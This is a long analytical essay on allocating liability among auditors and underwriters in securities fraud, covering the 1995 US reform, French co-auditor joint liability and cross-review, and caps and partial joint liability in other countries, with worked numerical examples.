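Lawyers disagree about whose fault counts towards the total. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot use section 10(b) to sue people who merely aided a fraud. Suppose a law firm aided the manager in the $100 million fraud, and the jury finds it 20% at fault. If the firm's fault counts and the remaining 80% is divided in the same ratio as before, the auditor's share falls from $20 million to $16 million, and investors cannot collect the law firm's $20 million from anyone.

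Lobdell and Napolitan (2012), in *Apportionment of Liability Under the PSLRA*, argue that the jury should count the law firm's fault. Both were lawyers at a firm that defends companies in such cases. They point out that the Act measures each share against the fault of "all persons who caused or contributed to the loss", whether or not those people broke the securities laws. An early draft of the Act also counted the investors' fault.

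Most commentators disagree, according to Lobdell and Napolitan. They worry that investors would recover too little and that defendants would prolong trials by blaming everyone they could. They also ask why the jury has to decide whether each person broke the law if the answer doesn't affect the percentages. The trial court in the Enron case agreed with them in 2006 and required defendants who blamed an outsider to show that investors could have sued that person and that the person had broken the securities laws. An appeals court reversed the decision the next year, which weakens it as a precedent, but several other trial courts have given juries similar instructions. Lobdell and Napolitan's reading fits the words of the Act better, though the narrower reading fits better with the Act's provisions for protecting investors when a defendant cannot pay.

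### When a defendant cannot pay

The 1995 law's provisions for uncollectible shares are a compromise between joint and several liability and proportionate liability. Investors have six months after the final judgment to ask the court to declare a defendant's share uncollectible. Defendants who knowingly broke the law are already liable for the whole loss, so investors must try to collect from them first. If that fails, each reckless defendant owes part of the uncollectible share in proportion to its fault. But this extra payment cannot exceed half of what the defendant already owed.

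In the $100 million fraud, suppose investors sue under the 1934 Act and the jury finds the auditor and the underwriter were reckless. The manager acted knowingly but is bankrupt, so $70 million cannot be collected.

The auditor is 20% at fault, so it would owe 20% of the $70 million, or $14 million, on top of its own $20 million. The cap reduces the extra payment to $10 million, for a total of $30 million. The underwriter would owe an extra $7 million, which the cap reduces to $5 million, for a total of $15 million. Investors therefore recover $45 million and lose $55 million.

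This calculation follows Lobdell and Napolitan's reading of "in proportion". The phrase could also mean that the two gatekeepers divide the whole $70 million, with the auditor paying two thirds and the underwriter one third. Their extra payments would then be larger before the cap but the same after it. On Lobdell and Napolitan's reading, the cap reduces these payments only when more than half of the total damages are uncollectible. If the manager could pay $30 million, $40 million would be uncollectible. The auditor would owe an extra $8 million and the underwriter an extra $4 million, both below the cap, and investors would recover $72 million in total.

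Bryan gave the Senate a similar example, in which a reckless defendant responsible for 10% of a $1 million loss pays at most $150,000. D'Amato had said earlier in the debate that a defendant's payment could double, but the Act caps the increase at 50%.

Senators Shelby and Bryan proposed an amendment to remove the cap. Reckless defendants would still have paid in proportion to their fault, but together they would have had to cover the whole uncollectible share. This arrangement is essentially the "supplementary contribution" that the New Zealand Law Commission later recommended. The Senate rejected the amendment by 56 votes to 30.

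The next table compares the results in millions of dollars, assuming that the auditor and the underwriter can pay and that the percentages of fault stay the same.

| Rule | Auditor | Underwriter | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure proportionate liability | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| 1995 Act, both gatekeepers reckless | 30 | 15 | 55 |
| 1995 Act, auditor knew of the fraud | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Rejected amendment, both gatekeepers reckless | 67 | 33 | 0 |

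If the jury counted the law firm's 20% of the fault, investors would recover $36 million instead of $45 million, because the Act redistributes only defendants' shares and the law firm is not a defendant. The auditor would pay $16 million plus an extra $8 million, and the underwriter would pay $8 million plus an extra $4 million.

The cap also weakens the auditor's incentive to check. In the earlier example, a $5 million audit prevents an expected loss of $10 million. An auditor that bears 30% of that loss saves only $3 million by checking, compared with $6.7 million under the rejected amendment. This assumes the careless audit would count as reckless. If the audit were only negligent, the auditor would owe nothing under section 10(b), and the loss-sharing rule would not affect its decision.

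The prospect of owing $90 million instead of $30 million discourages an auditor from investigating its suspicions only if the auditor might approve the accounts even after confirming a fraud, perhaps to keep the client. An auditor that confirms a fraud and refuses to approve the accounts does not owe the $90 million.

An auditor that has paid extra can try to recover the money from the manager, from anyone else who acted knowingly, or from a reckless defendant that paid less than its part of the uncollectible share. For example, if the manager turned out to have $10 million in a hidden bank account, the auditor could seek contribution from the manager.

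### The exception for small investors

The cap does not apply to individual investors who were worth less than $200,000 and whose damages are more than 10% of their wealth. Reckless defendants are jointly and severally liable to them for the uncollectible share. The Act measures investors' wealth just before they bought or sold the shares and includes the value of their homes.

Suppose a retiree worth $150,000 lost $20,000 in the fraud. The loss is about 13% of the retiree's wealth, so the retiree can recover all $20,000, including the manager's $14,000 share. If the same retiree had lost only $14,000, or just over 9%, the exception would not apply. The retiree would recover about 45%, or $6,300, and end up poorer than after the larger loss. Someone worth $250,000 who lost $100,000 would also recover only about 45%.

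During the debate, Senator Faircloth of North Carolina said the exception would protect about 99% of Americans. Dodd cited a median family net worth of $47,200. Neither figure accounts for the requirement that an investor's damages exceed 10% of their wealth. Shelby objected that many retirees with a paid-off house would be too rich to qualify. The exception covers only individuals, so it leaves out pension funds, even though a fund's losses may fall on people of modest means.

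### Lawsuits outside the reform

Auditors sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 remain jointly and severally liable. Among Section 11 defendants, the reform benefits only outside directors, who are board members outside the company's management. Steinberg and Olive (1997), in *Contribution and Proportionate Liability under the Federal Securities Laws*, note that Section 11 expressly imposes joint and several liability. By contrast, courts had inferred the rule in cases under Section 10(b) of the 1934 Act.

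Section 11 is a large exception, because a careless auditor that cannot establish the due diligence defence may owe the whole loss under it, although the same auditor would owe nothing under Section 10(b). The reform mainly helps auditors when investors have relied on annual accounts to trade existing shares.

The reform would not cover the $100 million fraud as first described, because the company sold the shares using false accounts and the gatekeepers were careless rather than reckless. Investors would sue under Section 11, as WorldCom's bondholders did, and could collect the whole loss from either gatekeeper.

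At first, investors could also avoid the reform by suing in state courts under state law. Shorter (1998), in *Securities Litigation Reform*, reports that investors filed 79 securities class actions in state courts in the first ten months of 1996, up from 48 in the same period of 1995. This increase is weak evidence that proportionate liability itself drove investors away from federal courts, because the Act had also made it harder to start a federal case and to obtain the defendant's documents. In November 1998, Congress moved most state-court securities class actions to federal courts.

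### How often juries set the percentages

Juries rarely get to divide the fault, because most cases end before trial. D'Amato told the Senate that 93% of securities class actions settled, and Dodd put the figure at about 98%. According to Mednick and Peck's data, the six largest accounting firms settled, won or lost 396 audit-related cases between 1990 and 1992. Only 31 of these, or about 8%, went to trial, and the plaintiffs won 13 of them.

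Trials remained rare after the reform. As of May 2012, according to Lobdell and Napolitan, the Enron decision was the only published opinion to discuss the limits on proportionate liability. They found verdict forms dealing with percentages of fault in at least three other cases, all from 2010 and 2011, against the internet company Homestore, the bank BankAtlantic and the media group Vivendi. For comparison, investors sued about 140 companies in 1993 alone.

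A gatekeeper's expected payment therefore depends mostly on settlements. The liability rule still matters because each side decides what to offer or accept based on what it expects would happen at trial.

### How the two rules affect settlement

In an example from Kornhauser and Revesz, a claimant sues two solvent defendants, here called the auditor and the underwriter, for $100. They are equally at fault, and the claimant has a 50% chance of winning against each. A trial costs nothing. If one defendant settles, the claimant can still sue the other for $100 minus the settlement.

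Under proportionate liability, each defendant has a 50% chance of owing $50, so each expects to pay $25 and is willing to settle for that. One defendant's decision does not affect the other's. If a trial would cost each side $5, any settlement between $20 and $30 would leave both sides better off.

Under joint and several liability, the result depends on whether the claimant's chances against the two defendants are connected. If they are independent, the claimant expects to recover $75 at trial, or $37.50 from each defendant, because beating either one is enough to collect the full damages.

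The parties would find it difficult to settle for that amount. If the auditor pays $37.50, the claimant can collect at most $62.50 from the underwriter and has only a 50% chance of doing so. The underwriter would rather face an expected loss of $31.25 at trial than pay $37.50 to settle. The claimant would then expect $68.75 in total, less than the $75 expected from suing both. Both cases therefore go to trial unless legal costs are high enough to make settling worthwhile.

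If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, the claimant beats both defendants or neither, and expects $50 at trial. The claimant can get more by settling with each defendant separately. The auditor will settle for $25, because that is what it would expect to pay if both went to trial. This leaves the underwriter with a 50% chance of owing the other $75, so it will pay $37.50 to settle, and the claimant collects $62.50 in total.

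| Rule | Claimant's expected recovery at trial | Result without legal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | 50 | Both settle, for 50 in total |
| Joint and several, independent outcomes | 75 | Both go to trial |
| Joint and several, correlated outcomes | 50 | Both settle, for 62.50 in total |

When the defendants' outcomes are correlated, the last one to settle pays more than it would have expected to pay if everyone had gone to trial. This case comes closest to the forced settlements that accounting firms complained about.

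Joint and several liability can also make a defendant with little fault pay as much as one with a lot. Suppose the auditor is 25% at fault and the underwriter 75%, the outcomes are independent, and a trial would cost each defendant $10. Kornhauser and Revesz's formula for the settlement that each will accept is:

*S* = (*pD* + *t*) / (1 + *p*)

Here *p* is the chance of losing, *D* is the total damages and *t* is a defendant's trial costs. Fault does not appear in the formula because a defendant who refuses to settle after the other has settled risks paying all the remaining damages. Each therefore pays $40. Under proportionate liability, the auditor would pay at most $22.50 to avoid a trial, and the underwriter would pay at most $47.50.

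In real cases, the outcomes for two gatekeepers are usually partly correlated. Whether the accounts were false is the same question for both, but one may have been reckless and the other not. Dopuch, Ingberman and King (1997), in *An experimental investigation of multi-defendant bargaining*, studied bargaining under the two liability rules with a more realistic connection between an auditor's liability and a manager's. As Kornhauser and Revesz describe the experiment, the auditor could be liable only if the manager was, as securities law requires. If the manager was liable, the auditor's outcome was determined independently.

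With this connection, the claimant can win against the auditor only if it also wins against the manager. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the manager loses and, if so, a 50% chance that the auditor loses too. If both can pay, the claimant's expected recovery under joint and several liability is $50, compared with $75 in the example with independent outcomes. If the manager is bankrupt, the claimant collects only when both lose, which has a 25% chance of happening. If the two are equally at fault, the expected recovery is then $25 under joint and several liability and $12.50 under proportionate liability.

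### Settling under the 1995 Act

Steinberg and Olive explain that the Act changed how a settlement affects the other defendants, a question on which courts had disagreed. Once a defendant settles, the other defendants cannot seek contribution from it, and it generally cannot seek contribution from them. The court reduces any later judgment by the settlement amount or by the settling defendant's percentage of fault, whichever is larger.

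Investors bear the risk of settling for too little. In the $100 million fraud, suppose the auditor settles for $12 million and a jury later finds it 20% at fault. The court reduces the judgment by $20 million, so investors lose the $8 million difference. If the auditor had settled for $25 million, the court would have reduced the judgment by $25 million, and the extra $5 million would have benefited the remaining defendants.

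The Act's settlement rule prevents a claimant from playing defendants against each other, as the claimant does in Kornhauser and Revesz's example with correlated outcomes. There, a claimant who accepted $10 from the auditor could still seek $90 from the underwriter and would expect $55 in total. Under the Act, the claimant could seek only $50 from the underwriter and would expect $35 in total, and so would refuse the $10. This protection applies even when both defendants acted knowingly and are jointly and severally liable.

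But the same rule makes it harder to settle with jointly liable defendants if the outcomes of their trials are independent. After a $37.50 settlement with the auditor, the claimant would expect only $25 more from the underwriter. The total of $62.50 is even further below the $75 expected from taking both to trial.

For a reckless auditor, the limit on its share probably matters more. Suppose the auditor in the $100 million fraud has a 50% chance of losing and no legal costs. If solvent defendants split the uncollectible share by relative fault, the auditor would bear $67 million after a loss, so it would pay up to $33.5 million to settle. Under the Act, a reckless auditor would owe at most $30 million, so it would pay at most $15 million to settle. Steinberg and Olive note that Congress explicitly wanted to reduce the settlement value of such cases.

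That value rises again if the jury might find that the auditor knew about the fraud. If the jury has a 40% chance of finding recklessness and a 10% chance of finding knowledge, the auditor's expected payment is $21 million, although its overall chance of losing is still 50%. Investors' lawyers therefore have a strong reason to look for an email or a note in the audit files showing that someone at the firm knew the figures were false.

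## Joint liability of French co-auditors

The 1995 Act limits what a reckless US auditor owes for other people's fault, but French law can make either of two auditors who sign the same report pay for the whole loss. French law also requires each auditor to check the other's work.

France has required companies that sell shares to the public to have two auditors since 1966. According to H2A's *Le co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022), the requirement now also covers companies that must publish group accounts, as well as banks and political parties above a certain size. H2A, the French audit regulator, replaced an earlier body called H3C after a reform in December 2023. The two auditors must come from firms that share no managers or network and have no financial ties to each other. They divide the work but issue a single report.

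A US lead auditor can instead tell investors which part of a company another firm audited. According to McCombs School of Business' *For Divided Audit Disclosure, Benefits Can Outweigh Risks*, this seems to give lead auditors some protection from lawsuits. But within a year, clients dismissed 11% of the auditors who divided responsibility, compared with 7% of those who did not. French co-auditors cannot protect themselves in this way, because both give an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

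### From individual fault to joint liability

In principle, each French auditor is liable only for its own fault. Article L822-17 of the Commercial Code (its number before the 2023 reform) makes auditors liable to the company and to third parties for harm caused by their faults and negligence. They are not liable for offences by the company's managers unless they knew about the offences and left them out of their report. An auditor that carelessly missed an offence still appears to be liable for its own negligence, though not for the offence itself.

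H3C's *Foire aux questions sur l'exercice du co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022) explains how this individual liability can become joint. Auditors who sign a common report count as holding the same opinion unless the report records a disagreement, so a court could find that both committed the same fault. If each auditor's fault contributed to the loss, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the auditor that pays can then recover the other's share.

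Suppose Firm A audits a company's inventory without counting it, and Firm B approves Firm A's work without reviewing that work. A bank then loses €30 million by lending against inventory that does not exist. If a court finds both firms at fault, the bank can collect the full €30 million from Firm B, which must then try to recover Firm A's share.

H3C does not explain how a court should set the two firms' shares. It says only that a court "could" find that they committed the same fault, so an auditor that signed the report but can prove it did everything the professional standards required has a defence.

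French lawyers distinguish this kind of joint liability, which they call *solidaire*, from liability *in solidum*. A debt is *solidaire* only if a statute or a contract makes it so, while courts developed *in solidum* liability for people whose separate faults cause the same damage. Either way, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. The differences are technical. For example, suing one debtor stops the time limit from running against the others only if the debt is *solidaire*. H3C uses the word *solidairement*, but the distinction barely affects how much an auditor gains by checking.

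A victim must also prove that the auditor's fault caused the loss. RF Comptable (2024), a French accounting journal, describes a company that failed to do so. The company had direct access to the ratio of its revenue to its payroll and had never changed its staffing in response, so the court was not satisfied that the auditors' lapse had caused the loss. French auditors can therefore argue that a proper check would have made no difference, a defence that WorldCom's underwriters did not have.

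This defence may be weaker when two auditors are at fault, because H3C's test is whether each fault contributed to the loss. If courts read "contributed" broadly, two auditors who each missed a different fatal error could not both escape liability by arguing that the other error would have ruined investors anyway.

H3C adds that auditors' professional insurance covers the risk of having to pay for a co-auditor, which makes victims more likely to collect. This insurance is compulsory, and *Article R822-37 of the French Commercial code* extends the obligation to audit firms.

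In disciplinary cases, the regulator assesses each auditor's conduct separately and can punish both for the same fault. The same applies to administrative penalties from the AMF, the French financial markets regulator. When auditors share damages, each bears only part of the total, but a fine for one does not reduce the other's.

### Checking the other auditor's work

The professional standard for joint audits is now article A. 821-65 of the Commercial Code. Each auditor first studies the company and assesses the risks independently. The two then compare their assessments, agree on what to test and divide the work.

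The division of work must be balanced. H3C treats a 10/90 split of hours or fees as clearly unbalanced. For less extreme splits, it also considers each team's experience and the kind of work each firm does, so it may accept a 70/30 split but reject a 50/50 one. One auditor cannot do most of the audit while the other only reviews it. An auditor's lack of expertise does not justify an unequal split, because an auditor that does not understand the work cannot review it properly either.

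The auditors must also regularly exchange at least some of their tasks during their appointment, which usually lasts six years, though H3C sets no fixed interval. H3C does not consider a joint audit fully effective if the division of work is permanent, even if the auditors review each other's work. Rotation also gives each auditor a reason to be thorough, because the other firm may later take over the same area and find what the first one missed.

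The most important rule is cross-review, which requires each auditor to judge whether the other did the agreed work, collected enough evidence and reached sensible conclusions. An auditor that is not convinced must do whatever further work it needs to support its own opinion. The review must happen early enough to leave time for that work, and the reviewers must have suitable experience.

According to H3C, an auditor who reviews a co-auditor's work must show in their own file which of the other auditor's documents they examined, what the two discussed and what extra work the reviewer thought necessary. Copying the other auditor's file does not meet this requirement. H3C also said, in answer to a question, that it is not enough for the reviewer to know the company well, trust the other auditor, talk to them regularly and attend the closing meetings with management.

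A French co-auditor must examine the other auditor's work even if nothing looks wrong. This is stricter than the US rule for underwriters, who can rely on audited accounts until they find a red flag.

In the earlier example of two monitors guarding against different errors, the expected harm was 50 even when both were careful. Suppose they are co-auditors, and a proper cross-review by either one catches half of the errors the other missed. One review reduces the expected harm to 40, and a second reduces it to 27.5. If they only talk and accept each other's conclusions, it stays at 50.

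Without a duty to review, an auditor that always bore half the loss would gain only 6.25 from doing the second review, although the review prevents an expected loss of 12.5. The duty makes skipping the review a fault, so if all the other work were done properly, the auditor that skipped it would be the only one at fault and would have to pay the full 12.5. The duty therefore gives joint auditors the same kind of incentive as the negligence rule in the earlier models, if courts can tell who did the review, which the written record helps them do.

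Auditors who cannot agree on their respective contributions to the audit must ask the head of their regional professional body to mediate. If they disagree about the accounts, the report must state both opinions. An auditor that thinks the other is wrong can therefore avoid endorsing the other's opinion, but only by making the dispute public. Few companies would welcome that, so the possibility should give a worried auditor some influence over both the other auditor and the client.

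### The French Communist Party's accounts

H2A's *Décision de la Commission des sanctions N° FR 2023-47* (2025) shows how the regulator treats one of two co-auditors. In June 2016, Jérôme Szlifke and a co-auditor approved the French Communist Party's 2015 accounts without reservations. The accounts covered the national party, 96 local federations and several related companies and associations. The party's income was more than €28 million, and the auditors treated errors above €159,000 as significant.

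Szlifke had briefly reviewed four federations and four property companies, which together made up about 5% of the income. He said his co-auditor had covered eight more federations and two property companies, which made up another 19%, so between them they had examined 24%.

The commission did not let him rely on the other auditor's 19%. His file did not describe the nature or extent of the co-auditor's work or assess whether it was adequate. Even his own 5% was of limited value, because he had done only a brief review rather than an audit. The file also contained no work on how the party had estimated a provision of about €1 million for future election campaigns, and no record of a cross-review of the provisions.

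Szlifke also argued that the auditors had considerable assurance that the income figures were complete, because a public commission already monitored the party's funding. H2A's commission replied that he could not rely on checks that had a different purpose. It also found that the party had wrongly charged about €200,000 for a 2016 congress to its 2015 accounts.

The commission fined Szlifke €25,000, half of what the regulator had requested, and gave him a suspended one-year ban from auditing. Article L. 821-71 of the code now sets the possible penalties, and article L. 821-70 defines the punishable faults. The normal maximum fine for an individual is €250,000.

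In the same decision, the commission struck another auditor, Jean-Paul Marie, off the register over the accounts of an unrelated health insurer. It did not judge Szlifke's co-auditor on the party's accounts, so it did not divide the blame between the two. It cited Szlifke's income, the seriousness of the case and his later record as reasons for his penalty, and did not mention reducing it to reflect the second auditor's signature. This is consistent with H3C's position that disciplinary responsibility is individual. A civil court awarding damages would have had to decide whether each auditor's fault contributed to a loss, and the auditors could then have disputed who should finally bear it.

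The case also shows that regulators enforce the duty of cross-review that they write into standards. But the penalty came almost nine years after Szlifke signed the report. An auditor deciding how much time to spend on a review may give little weight to a fine that distant.

### How far free-riding depends on the division of damages

*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) challenges the idea that two auditors are better than one. It compares an audit by one big firm with joint audits by two big firms and by a big firm and a small one. The European Commission was then interested in pairing big firms with small ones, because it wanted smaller firms to win more of the work on large companies.

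In the model, a misstatement leads to losses, such as those from lawsuits and a damaged reputation. A big firm bears a larger share of these losses than a small firm, and it can also produce precise audit evidence more cheaply. Two big firms produce evidence as precise as one big firm does, and charge lower fees if working together involves no fixed cost. A big and a small firm produce less precise evidence than one big firm because of free-riding.

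A simpler example shows the same pattern. Suppose each unit of evidence reduces the expected cost of a misstatement by 16. A big firm's first unit costs 1 to collect, its second costs 2, and so on. A small firm pays twice as much for each unit. Each firm keeps collecting evidence until the next unit would cost more than it saves that firm.

| Auditors | Shares of the misstatement cost | Units each collects | Total |
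|---|---|---|---|
| One big firm | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| Two big firms | 50% and 50% | 8 and 8 | 16 |
| A big and a small firm | 75% and 25% | 12 and 2 | 14 |
| A big and a small firm | 50% and 50% | 8 and 4 | 12 |
| Two big firms | 75% and 25% | 12 and 4 | 16 |

Two big firms also free-ride on each other, since each collects only half as much evidence as it would alone. But together they collect as much as one firm would alone, at a cost of 72 instead of 136, because each stops before further evidence becomes expensive. When one of the two firms is small, total evidence falls because part of the responsibility goes to a firm with higher costs of collecting it.

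In this example, the shortfall depends more on the small firm's higher costs, and on the assumption that the two firms divide a single cost, than on how they divide it. Making the big firm bear more of the cost does not cause the shortfall, since an equal split makes it larger and an unequal split between two equally efficient firms causes none. If each firm expected to bear the full cost itself, the big firm would collect 16 units and the small one 8, for a total of 24.

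Some costs of a bad audit are closer to that second case. A personal fine does not shrink because there is another auditor, and a scandal can damage both firms' reputations. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* includes reputation among the costs that the firms divide, with the big firm bearing a larger proportion. To the extent that each firm suffers a separate loss of reputation, free-riding should be less severe than the model implies.

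Joint liability can also reduce the shortfall when the small firm has little money. Suppose a misstatement would cost investors €100 million, a court would find the two firms equally at fault, and the small firm could pay only €25 million. Under joint and several liability, the big firm would pay the other €75 million, and the firms would collect 14 units of evidence in total. Under proportionate liability, the big firm would pay only €50 million, leaving investors to bear the remaining €25 million. The firms would then collect 10 units, 8 by the big firm and 2 by the small one. However, the big firm might refuse to work with a partner with so little money.

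French rules also limit free-riding. French joint auditors must review each other's files, whereas Deng and colleagues describe joint auditors as working at the same time but separately. In the 75/25 example, the small firm does only about 7% of the work, measured by cost, which H3C would regard as plainly unbalanced. However, requiring a small firm to do more work does not make its work as good as the big firm's.

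### Evidence from French audits

Studies of French companies disagree about whether two auditors are worth the extra cost. In *Mandated joint audits*, a study of a large sample of European companies, McMeeking and Pomare find that French companies with compulsory joint audits pay higher fees but have lower audit risk. They think the higher fees reflect extra effort. Their further evidence of quality is auditors' willingness to warn that a company may not survive.

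The CFO's *Joint audits* reports that French companies pay more for audits than British or Italian ones, but that these higher fees are not associated with less manipulation of reported profits. An auditor can still be better at warning of a collapse without being better at preventing a company from smoothing its profits. The higher fees suggest that working together has costs that the basic version of Deng and colleagues' model leaves out. H2A argues that joint audits do not double the cost, because the firms do not do the work twice, but accepts that coordination and cross-review add to it.

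Neither study can show whether joint liability makes auditors more careful, because French co-auditors face joint liability together with compulsory cross-review, rotation and personal penalties. If their audits are better than those in other countries, any of these rules could be the reason. Marnet, Barone and Gwilliam suggest in *Joint audit* that a second auditor also counteracts the biases that lead a single auditor to look for evidence confirming what it already believes. That benefit could exist even if each auditor were liable only for its own share.

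Evidence from Denmark does not settle the matter either. Denmark required joint audits from 1930 until 2005, and by 2009 only 19 of 182 Danish companies still had more than one auditor, according to figures that Deng and colleagues cite. This suggests that most companies did not think a second auditor was worth paying for, although investors might have disagreed. A company that drops its second auditor loses both the second check and the second firm that investors could sue, so comparing its audits before and after would not separate the two effects.

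A better test would compare gatekeepers who face joint liability with and without a duty to review each other's work. The closest example of the second group is the WorldCom banks, which had no such duty. Most of them left the investigation to the two lead banks despite the prospect of enormous claims. This is one case, and underwriters are not auditors, but it suggests that the threat of liability may not be enough to make gatekeepers check each other.

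## Caps and partial joint liability in other countries

Outside France, several countries have looked for ways to limit what a gatekeeper owes. Their rules differ mainly in who bears the uncollectible share.

### Who bears the bankrupt party's share

In Australia, the victim bears the share of any defendant who cannot pay. The country moved to proportionate liability in 2004, according to Ha's *A Comparative Study on Auditors' Negligent Liability* (2024). The New Zealand Law Commission reports in its *Review of Joint and Several Liability* (2012) that uncertainty over professionals' insurance was a major reason why every state agreed to the change. The rule covers economic loss, including investors' losses, but not personal injury.

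South Korea has a compromise similar to the 1995 US Act. According to Ha, an auditor that did not act intentionally owes its own share, plus up to half as much again if another party cannot pay. Claimants with very low incomes can still collect everything from the auditor. Canada's federal Business Corporations Act also limits the extra payment to 50% of a defendant's own share, for losses caused by errors in a company's financial information.

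Unlike the US Act, the Korean rule applies to ordinary carelessness. The auditor must also prove that it did its job, unless the claimant is the client or a financial institution. Shifting the burden of proof in this way partly makes up for the smaller payment. If the shift raised a careless auditor's chance of losing in court from 40% to 80%, an auditor that owed 30% of the loss would expect to pay as much as one that owed 60% under the ordinary burden of proof. But a careful auditor with poor records may also lose.

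Connecticut has two formulas for reallocating uncollectible shares in negligence cases involving injuries or damaged property. For losses such as medical bills, the solvent defendants take over the whole uncollectible share in proportion to their fault. For pain and suffering, each takes over only its own percentage of that share. Neither formula applies to securities fraud, but the table shows what each would do in the $100 million fraud. The last column shows what the auditor would save by doing the $5 million audit from the earlier example, which prevents an expected loss of $10 million. Figures are in millions of dollars.

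| Treatment of the manager's $70 million share | Auditor pays | Underwriter pays | Investors bear | Auditor's saving from a careful audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors bear it all (Australia) | 20 | 10 | 70 | 2 |
| Gatekeepers' payments rise by up to half (Korea, Canada) | 30 | 15 | 55 | 3 |
| Each gatekeeper takes its own percentage (Connecticut, pain and suffering) | 34 | 17 | 49 | 3.4 |
| Gatekeepers take it all (Connecticut, medical bills) | 67 | 33 | 0 | 6.7 |

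The audit is worth its cost to the auditor only under the last rule. The two compromises noticeably increase how much investors recover but hardly change the auditor's incentive to check.

### Limits by contract and by statute

The United Kingdom has kept joint and several liability for auditors but limits who can sue them. In *Caparo* (1990), its highest court held that a company's auditor generally owes no duty to outsiders who buy shares in reliance on the accounts. Ha points out that this protects auditors from a large number of claims at the expense of investors who can no longer sue. Those investors are worse off than they would be under proportionate liability, because they collect nothing from the auditor.

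The Companies Act 2006 also lets a company and its auditor agree to limit the auditor's liability to the company for one year's audit. Shareholders must approve the agreement, which is a sensible safeguard because the auditor checks the accounts of the managers who negotiate it. If the limit is lower than a fair and reasonable amount, that amount becomes the limit.

In 2008 the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that member states limit the liability of listed companies' auditors, except for intentional breaches of duty. States could cap liability at a set sum or by a formula, make it proportionate, or allow limits set by contract.

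New Zealand considered caps too. In 1998 the Law Commission recommended keeping joint and several liability, but the government asked it to look again in 2011 after two crises. In one, thousands of buildings leaked and rotted, and many of the small firms that built them became insolvent. Some developers had used a separate company for each project, which left local councils as the only solvent defendants. In the other, more than 60 finance companies failed between 2006 and 2010, and their bond and debenture holders lost over $3 billion.

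A developer can deliberately make its share uncollectible by keeping no money in the single-project company that does the work. Proportionate liability or a cap would protect the council from this, but at the homeowner's expense. The Commission again favoured joint and several liability in 2014.

### Joint liability for part of the loss in China

China's Securities Law makes underwriters and auditors jointly and severally liable with the company for false statements, unless they prove they were not at fault. Courts long took this to mean that a gatekeeper was liable for either all of the investors' losses or none of them.

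刘 and 邓 (2021), lawyers at Han Kun, a Chinese firm that defends financial institutions, argue in *证券虚假陈述中介机构责任新格局* that this all-or-nothing rule also protected fraudsters. They say judges who did not want to ruin a gatekeeper over a small mistake reduced the total damages, for example by choosing a date on which the fraud became public that gave a lower figure. The company and its controlling shareholder therefore also paid less. A court that can limit the gatekeeper's liability directly has no need to reduce the total.

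In January 2020, a Chengdu court limited joint liability in a case against Huaze, a cobalt and nickel company. It made the auditor jointly liable for 60% of the loss and the sponsor, the investment bank that vouches for a company's securities, jointly liable for 40%. The Sichuan High Court overturned the limits on appeal and made both liable for the full loss.

The first such limits to stand after an appeal came in May 2021, in a case about false statements during a major restructuring of Zhong'anke, a listed company. The Shanghai High Court made the financial adviser jointly liable for 25% of the loss and the auditor for 15%. It considered each party's conduct, degree of fault and contribution to investors' losses, and found both negligent rather than dishonest.

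The court also needed a legal basis for setting percentages, because the statute mentions none. It noted that the 1998 version of the law had made professionals liable only for the part of the loss they were responsible for. Lawmakers dropped those words in 2005, but the court took the earlier wording as evidence that joint liability need not cover the whole loss. 刘 and 邓 admire the argument but accept that the judges may have started from the conclusion they wanted.

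### The Wuyang and Kangmei judgments

Percentage limits did not help the main gatekeepers in the next two big cases. Wuyang, a construction company, sold bonds to the public and later defaulted. To qualify for the sale, it had to show that its average profit over three years would cover a year's interest. It did so by offsetting what customers owed it against what it owed others, which let it set aside less for bad debts and report higher profits.

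In December 2020 a Hangzhou court ruled on claims by 487 investors against six defendants (丁, 2021, *证券发行中介机构虚假陈述的责任分析*). The defendants included the underwriter, the auditor, a law firm and the credit-rating agency Dagong. The court limited Dagong's joint liability to 10% of the loss and the law firm's to 5%, but held the underwriter and the auditor liable for all of it. The Zhejiang High Court upheld the judgment in September 2021.

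刘 and 邓 (2021), in *“五洋债”中介机构 7.4 亿天价赔偿的启示与对裁判的思考*, put the total compensation in the Wuyang bond case at about 740 million yuan. This was almost ten times the underwriter's 2020 net profit and more than 1,200 times what the auditor earned from the job.

The underwriter had been careless. When its internal reviewers asked about unpaid customer bills, the project team assured them that the risk was small, although it had only asked Wuyang. The team also told them that every investment property had a valuation report, but it had not obtained all the reports.

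But 刘 and 邓 object that these failings had little to do with the false profits, which were an accounting matter for the auditor. The law firm and the rating agency had also made mistakes unrelated to the false profits, and they owed 5% and 10%. The courts never explained why the underwriter owed 100%, though the appeal court noted that it had promised to buy any unsold bonds and so shared the company's interest in selling them. 刘 and 邓 reply that this promise also gave the underwriter a reason to check carefully, since it might have ended up owning the bonds.

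Kangmei, a drugmaker, inflated its revenue and cash by a total of nearly 30 billion yuan between 2016 and 2018. Caixin's *Kangmei Ordered to Pay $385 Million to Investors* (2021) reports that a Guangzhou court found that 52,037 investors had lost 2.46 billion yuan. According to HKU Business School's *集体诉讼制度首宗案例及其启示*, the court made the auditor jointly liable for the full amount because it had not carried out basic audit procedures. The court capped the liability of 13 directors and managers, five of them independent directors, at 20%, 10% or 5% of the losses.

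| Case | Gatekeepers liable for the whole loss | Gatekeepers with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Huaze, on appeal | Sponsor, auditor | None |
| Zhong'anke, on appeal | None | Financial adviser 25%, auditor 15% |
| Wuyang, on appeal | Underwriter, auditor | Rating agency 10%, law firm 5% |
| Kangmei, no appeal | Auditor | None |

Only one of the four auditors benefited from a limit. If courts consistently reserve full liability for auditors that skip basic procedures, auditors have a much stronger incentive to do the basic work than to go beyond it. In a $100 million fraud with a bankrupt manager, doing the basic work would reduce the auditor's liability from $100 million to perhaps $15 million, but any further work could save it at most another $15 million. An auditor also cannot predict its percentage with much confidence. 刘 and 邓 think two judges could reasonably differ by ten percentage points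 on the same facts.

### What the percentage means

In *证券实务参取：按比例连带责任如何内部追偿？*, 尤 and 赵 suggest why a gatekeeper might be jointly liable for only part of a loss. In their theory, the company's fraud was enough to cause all the harm, while the gatekeeper's carelessness was enough to cause only some of it. The two are jointly liable for the part that both were enough to cause, and the company alone is liable for the rest.

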